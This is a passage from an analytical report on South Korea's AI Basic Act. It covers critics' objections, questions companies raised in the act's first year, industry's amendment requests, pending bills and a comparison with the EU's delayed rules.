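The association also said that South Korea was following the EU's restrictive model while the United States and Japan left companies freer, which could widen the technological gap between countries. The comparison with the EU is overstated, since the Korean act has no bans, no duties for most organisations that only use AI, and very low fines. The contrast with the United States is stronger at the federal level, but Colorado has also passed a risk-based AI law.

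In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min wrote that the draft decree favoured industry too much. It gave promotion so much priority, in Min's view, that the law's regulatory functions became "largely symbolic".

The association continued to press for delay. At an Assembly hearing in February 2025, its chairman, Park Seong-ho, said the government should phase in the rules and use the decree to define clearly whom they covered, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. The article's headline included a call for a grace period of two to three years. The ministry later chose a guidance period of at least one year.

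The Center for Free Enterprise, a free-market think tank, reported in March 2025 that companies welcomed greater legal certainty under the act and expected more support, but feared that the government would interpret the term "high-impact AI" broadly.

### ITIF's praise and criticism

ITIF, a Washington think tank, published a more detailed critique in September 2025. ITIF describes itself as an independent, non-partisan nonprofit, and the critique's description of the organisation does not list any funders.

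ITIF strongly supports the act's national plan and its measures on data, skilled workers, clusters, testing facilities and data centres. It argues that private companies invest too little in shared foundations because much of the benefit goes to others. The government planned to spend 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, up from 3.3 trillion in 2025, and ITIF thinks a central committee can direct such money well.

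But it would remove the priority for small companies, because large ones do most of the investing and can sell innovations worldwide. It also objects to the committee's power to recommend changes in regulation, which it says would make the committee a "master regulator". It calls for expert ministries to write the rules for fields such as medicine, finance and transport.

Its main criticisms concern the duties on companies. It says people can easily remove AI labels and Korean users will still see unlabelled content on foreign platforms, so users may trust unlabelled material too much. It would replace compulsory labels with voluntary standards for tracing where content came from, and with specific rules against harms such as deepfakes. These arguments show that labels cannot stop deliberate deception, but they are less persuasive against requiring companies to tell customers that an ordinary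 chatbot is AI.

ITIF also rejects computing power as a test of risk, because a developer can make a model much more capable with little extra training and more efficient methods soon make any threshold outdated. It wants the AI safety institute to test systems after release instead. The final decree partly addressed this objection by adding criteria on technology and risk, but Article 32 still does not apply to models below the threshold, however dangerous they are.

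ITIF fears that companies with high-impact AI will produce reports without making their systems any safer. It proposes that each ministry set measurable results for AI in its field, and that the national standards institute design tests for them. These tests could reveal faults that don't show up in a well-written risk plan. But the ministries would first have to agree on, for example, what counts as a fair hiring decision and how to measure it.

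ITIF says the revenue and user thresholds in Article 36 single out foreign firms for stricter oversight. This objection is weaker, because the article applies to companies with no office in South Korea, and a domestic representative mainly gives the ministry someone to contact.

### Shared complaints and conflicting remedies

Both sides consider the act's definitions unclear or too broad. In their joint opinion, the rights groups objected that defining AI as the electronic form of human intellectual abilities would cover old translation software. They recommended wording compatible with the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The act kept the broad definition of AI but added a separate one for an "AI system", which resembles the OECD's and is therefore close to what the rights groups wanted. ITIF objects to that second definition because it could include statistical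 models in spreadsheets, and says terms such as "autonomy" and "adaptability" have no clear technical meaning. It would limit the term "AI system" to machine learning systems with parameters unknown to the provider or user.

ITIF complains that the act penalises minor and systemic breaches alike. It wants heavier penalties for repeated or systemic breaches and mild ones for minor or first offences. The rights groups instead want penalties strong enough to make companies take their duties seriously.

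Jang and ITIF both want more rules for particular sectors. Jang wants separate laws on AI in areas such as health care and employment, because the science ministry's main job is to promote industry. ITIF wants the relevant ministries to set performance standards in place of much of the act's paperwork, whereas Jang wants more documentation, including from organisations such as hospitals.

As evidence, she cites Iruda, a chatbot that the startup Scatter Lab launched in December 2020 after training it on private conversations. When the privacy regulator asked how many children under 14 had data in the system, the company said it did not know because it had not kept a record. Testing the finished chatbot, as ITIF proposes, could have exposed offensive replies but not how many children's data the system contained.

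The two sides' demands on complaints conflict directly. The association wants to make it harder for a complaint to start an investigation, while the rights groups want anyone harmed by AI to be able to complain to a regulator. Under the act, the closest thing Jang's patient has to that right is a report to the ministry.

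## What the first year in force shows

According to DLA Piper, the National Information Society Agency, a public body, published practical guidelines on high-impact AI, generative AI and domestic representatives on 22 January 2026, the day the AI Basic Act took effect. Companies therefore received much of the advice on how to meet their duties on the day those duties began. The science ministry has largely held back from enforcing the duties, so most of the evidence since then concerns how clear they are.

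### Questions from companies

The ministry runs a support desk that gives companies free advice. By late September 2026 it had received 461 online enquiries, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), a newspaper report on confusion over the act. Of these, 212 concerned the transparency duties and 117 whether a system was high-impact. Industry had complained about both topics before the act took effect, and together they made up 71% of the enquiries. The figures don't show how many companies were still confused after the desk answered, or how many never asked.

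Under the ministry's labelling guidelines, an operator can mark AI output visibly or invisibly, for instance with machine-readable metadata. An operator that uses an invisible mark must also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Critics say this leaves companies little reason to use invisible marks. A lawyer told 조 that the duty should fall on the developers of AI models, because they have the technical means to embed such marks.

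Under the guidelines for high-impact AI, a company should judge whether its system's impact is significant by weighing the scope and frequency of possible harm, the consequences of a malfunction, and how much people actually intervene. Lee Keun-woo, a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, illustrates the test with recruitment software in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (이, 2026). Software that corrects typing errors in CVs only helps the recruiter, while software that ranks applicants in effect decides who is rejected. If the recruiter simply copies the ranking, having a person sign the decision is unlikely to take the system out of the high-impact category.

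That helps in clear cases, but lawyers still find many unclear ones. At a seminar on 16 November, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee asked whether the entry on hiring and lending also covers insurance premiums, automated investing and personnel decisions after hiring (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Lee thinks that promotion decisions and insurance underwriting could well fall under it, since the act gives hiring and lending only as examples. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants a statute or binding decree to set the criteria so that companies can predict the outcome.

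The ministry has accepted that its guidelines on high-impact AI need work and aims to publish revised ones in January 2027, or in the first half of the year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The minister is now Bae Kyung-hoon, who asked the Assembly for a minimal set of standards in 2024, when he was head of LG's AI research institute. He told 서울신문 that the country needed responsible development more than a slower pace.

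### The federation's 19 requests

On 29 October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, announced that it had sent the ministry 19 requests for changes, collected from its members. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026) describes the main ones.

The first concerns AI that companies build for their own staff. The act does not make clear whether such a company is an AI operator. The question is even harder when a holding company and its subsidiaries build a system together, because each is a separate legal entity. The federation wants the law to treat in-house AI differently from commercial services unless it is high-impact, and to count sharing a system within a corporate group as internal use if the companies meet security requirements.

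Lee Kwang-wook, another lawyer at Hwawoo, writes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026) that a company does not become a service operator merely because its employees use generative AI to summarise internal documents. A company that builds a system and supplies it to other firms in its group is harder to classify.

The federation also wants duties divided more clearly between developers and service operators, since the act imposes notice, labelling and risk management duties on both. Suppose a developer sells a general office assistant and a customer turns it into a service that screens loan applicants. The federation says the customer should then have to manage the risks. This is reasonable for the new use, because the developer may not know about it. But the customer will need information about the model, and developers currently only have to make an effort to provide it.

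The federation proposes making developers hand over their plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. In exchange, it would drop the rule that companies publish how they meet their high-impact duties, arguing that much of this information is technically sensitive. This would benefit service operators, but patients and job applicants would lose one of the few ways to find out how a company manages a system that affects them.

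The federation's complaint about generative AI is mainly about drafting. The act's definition could include a program that only outputs a score or a probability, which might then need an AI label on every prediction. The federation wants to limit the definition to AI meant to produce things like text, images and video. This would remove some pointless labels, but companies would also no longer have to tell users that a scoring system runs on AI unless the system is high-impact.

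The guidelines exempt AI used as a research tool from the high-impact duties, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers programs drug companies use to search for drug candidates or predict toxicity. The federation wants the ministry to list toxicity prediction done before human trials as exempt, and to let companies consult the health ministry and the drug regulator through a single office.

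Finally, the federation asked the ministry to finish two notices that specify how companies should carry out their safety duties. The ministry had published a draft on the duties for high-impact AI in March and another on the safety of very large models in July. It had adopted neither by 29 October, nine months after the duties took effect, and does not appear to have announced their adoption since. This is the federation's hardest complaint to answer, because it does not depend on how strict one thinks the law should be.

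### A bank that screens loans with its own AI

Kang's main example at the November seminar concerned a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications. The bank could argue as follows:

1. The act regulates companies that provide AI, or products and services that use it.
2. The bank provides loans to its customers and keeps the AI for internal work.
3. The bank is therefore neither a developer nor a service operator under the act.
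4. It owes applicants no notice that AI is assessing them.

Kang said that the law should rule out this reading, but did not say that the reading was correct. The act lists lending among its high-impact fields, so it would be odd if a bank could escape the duties this way. An applicant who doesn't know about the AI is also unlikely to question its result or ask for redress.

The gap is wider than in the rights groups' hospital example, where the supplier of the diagnostic product at least has duties. If a bank that builds its own system is not an operator, nobody has duties under the act for that system. The bank could then avoid the act by building a system that would be regulated if it bought it from another company.

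The federation's proposal would not protect the bank, because its exemption for in-house systems excludes high-impact AI. Large companies and the rights groups could probably accept the same amendment on this point, but they would still disagree over organisations that buy high-impact AI from someone else.

### The guidance period and the fines

The ministry has said it will generally hold off on fact-finding investigations and administrative fines for at least one year, so the guidance period can end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Lee Keun-woo stresses that the duties still apply while the government has suspended the sanctions. A company that launched a product in March without reviewing whether it was high-impact broke the law, even if the ministry would only have offered it advice.

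It is not clear whether the ministry has opened any investigation or imposed any fine since January. Even a confirmed total of zero would be weak evidence about whether the penalties work, because a fine deters a company that expects to pay it, and the ministry told companies in advance not to expect one. Companies that labelled their images anyway may have been protecting their reputation, satisfying a customer or preparing for 2027, and a credible threat of a fine might have persuaded those that did not.

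The suspension also blocks the usual route to a fine, which is disobeying an order issued after an investigation. Nobody can yet tell whether companies would obey such an order. The suspension also leaves untested both the rights groups' claim that 30 million won is too little and the internet companies' fear that trivial complaints would set off investigations.

Better evidence could come after the guidance period. Researchers could compare how many services carry the required labels before and after fines become possible, and see how companies respond to their first orders.

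If the ministry ended the guidance period on the earliest date but published its revised guidelines only in mid-2027, companies could face fines for several months before they had clearer criteria. The ministry can avoid this by extending the period, but anyone who wants the duties enforced would then have to wait longer.

### Amendments the Assembly has passed

The Assembly first amended the act on 30 December 2025, more than three weeks before it took effect. It merged nine bills, mainly to give a legal basis to projects the government had announced since 2024, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). The amendment renamed and enlarged the national committee, defined "training data", and let universities and companies set up AI research institutes with the ministry's approval.

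Some of the Act's provisions took effect six months later. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products and services first when making purchases, and the government has had new powers to support people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). A new procedure also confirms for public buyers that a product counts as AI, and is separate from the procedure for determining whether a system is high-impact.

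The amendment gave the rights groups stronger protection for vulnerable groups in impact assessments, but companies still only have to make an effort to carry out an assessment.

In October 2026 the ministry reported that a further amendment had passed. It requires anyone who creates AI training data through government-funded projects to supply it to AI Hub, a state data platform, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026). It also provides for a single service through which developers can find out where public and private data is held. The amendment builds on the act's original support for training data, but does not give people the overview they had wanted of what companies train their models on.

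### Bills still before the Assembly

Members introduced another nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes eight of them, and the table lists the seven with named sponsors.

| Sponsor | Proposal | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | Let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety | Tightens |
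| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Make operators limit in advance what an AI agent may do, and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems | Tightens |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Require public bodies to review security, control access and prevent data leaks when they use AI | Tightens |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | Add AI that strongly affects workers' postings, tasks and personnel management to high-impact AI | Tightens |
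| Lee Hun-gi, Democratic Party | State in law that developers may use training data that is not personal information | Loosens |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | Exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty | Loosens |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Have developers add machine-readable marks and service operators add labels that people can recognise | Divides the duty |

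The eighth bill would add children and teenagers to the groups for whom the government must make protective policies.

The 2024 bills tended to split by party, but these bills do not. Kim Sung-won, who in 2024 sponsored a bill with the "permit first, regulate later" principle, now wants the state to control the most dangerous models. Members of the Democratic Party proposed both bills that loosen the rules.

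Several bills address known complaints. Ahn's bill would address the complaint of the lawyer who wanted developers to embed the invisible marks, and Jeon's would settle part of Kang's question about personnel decisions. None of the eight would ban a use of AI, raise the maximum fine or give affected people a way to claim redress. In early August, seven of the nine bills were with the science committee and two were still open for public comment.

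### The November framework

On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for all future AI legislation. Members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years, according to 김. The committee wanted to stop ministries from writing rules that overlap or conflict.

Under the framework, ministries should now amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. Defence and national security are the main exception. Because the act excludes them, the government will first consider a separate law for them, as Yoo Sang-im suggested in December 2024. The framework also allows separate laws where speed matters to industry, and gives AI data centres as its example.

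The framework favours clarifying companies' existing duties over adding new ones. The government plans to legislate quickly if AI misuse creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it. This approach is closer to what industry asked for than to what the rights groups wanted, which was prohibitions and remedies in place before people were harmed.

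Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the Assembly's own research service, told the November seminar that the act does not deal adequately with compensation, or with how developers and the companies running a system should share liability. AI agents make the problem worse because they carry out tasks in many quick steps, and investigators may struggle to find the one that went wrong. Jung suggested keeping records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, and linking the act to existing compensation rules and insurance. But Jung also wanted the Assembly to assess the effects of any new regulation before passing it.

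### Hasty drafting or a fast-moving subject

The number of amendments and bills is poor evidence that the Assembly drafted the act too hastily. Members introduce AI bills on all kinds of subjects, and most of the first amendment wrote later government plans into law. The bills on AI agents and the most capable models respond to technology that has advanced a great deal since 2024.

Other problems were visible before the vote or within days of it. In October 2024 the rights groups asked who would count as an operator and who as a user, and Kang's bank example depends on much the same distinction. On 31 December 2024 the internet companies' association complained that the act set no specific standard for "significant impact", and companies were still asking the support desk about it in September 2026. A longer subcommittee review might have settled at least the distinction between operators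 and users. It is less likely to have settled the meaning of "significant impact", since any general test of seriousness leaves difficult cases.

The backers can reply that they always meant to pass a short law and revise it, and the Assembly has revised it quickly. But the amendments passed so far have mostly added support for industry. They have not changed the disputed definitions or the division of duties, the parts whose revision mattered most to both groups of critics.

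### Competitiveness and the EU's delay

It is hard to measure whether the act has made South Korean industry more competitive, as the ministry promised, because the ministry gave no estimate of the gain when it argued for the act. Total AI investment in 2026 would not show the act's effect either, because the government planned to triple its own AI spending that year and companies worldwide were investing heavily in AI. To isolate the effect, a study would have to compare similar companies that the act did and did not affect, or compare South Korea with a similar country that had no such law.

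A survey of companies could show whether they found the rules clear or had delayed a product because of them. Judging whether the delays harmed the country would require other evidence as well, and companies that want looser rules have a reason to report high costs.

Praise from businesses has similar limits. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon Web Services, the American cloud company, called South Korea's emphasis on guidance in the first year a useful reference for other countries. But the company sells AI services and benefits from light enforcement, and it praised the decision to hold back penalties more than the act's duties.

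Work on public data has produced some concrete results. A government system for sharing data between public bodies, on trial since September 2026, served 848 institutions and listed 54,768 shared datasets in October, according to 김. But the interior ministry runs the system, and the figures do not show whether creating it required the AI Basic Act or whether any company has built a better product as a result.

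Both sides in the dispute relied on comparisons with the EU's rules, some of which the EU has since delayed. *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* (이 and 남, 2026) reports that the EU's 2026 amendment postponed the duties on high-risk AI used in areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. South Korea's comparable duties therefore took effect more than 22 months before the first of these dates and more than 30 months before the second.

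This partly supports the internet companies' complaint about burdens. A Korean company selling hiring software at home already has to manage its risks and document its work, while a European company selling only in Europe can wait. But a European company that sells the same software in South Korea has to meet the Korean duties too, and the guidance period reduces the difference in practice. Korean companies also have less foreign experience to learn from, so the missing notices are a bigger problem.

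The EU postponed its deadline for high-risk AI, but its transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. That day the Commission also gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. The law firm Hwawoo warned Korean exporters that the EU had not dropped the high-risk requirements. Park Jung-ho, an executive at the Korean company NewenAI, expects the EU's rules to add to exporters' costs but thinks they could also make Korean AI more trusted abroad.

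Choi Kyung-jin, the Gachon University professor who argued for a short law in 2024, expects little immediate effect on Korean companies because they have been preparing for such rules for years. He thinks the government may draw on the EU's detailed standards when it revises the provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI.
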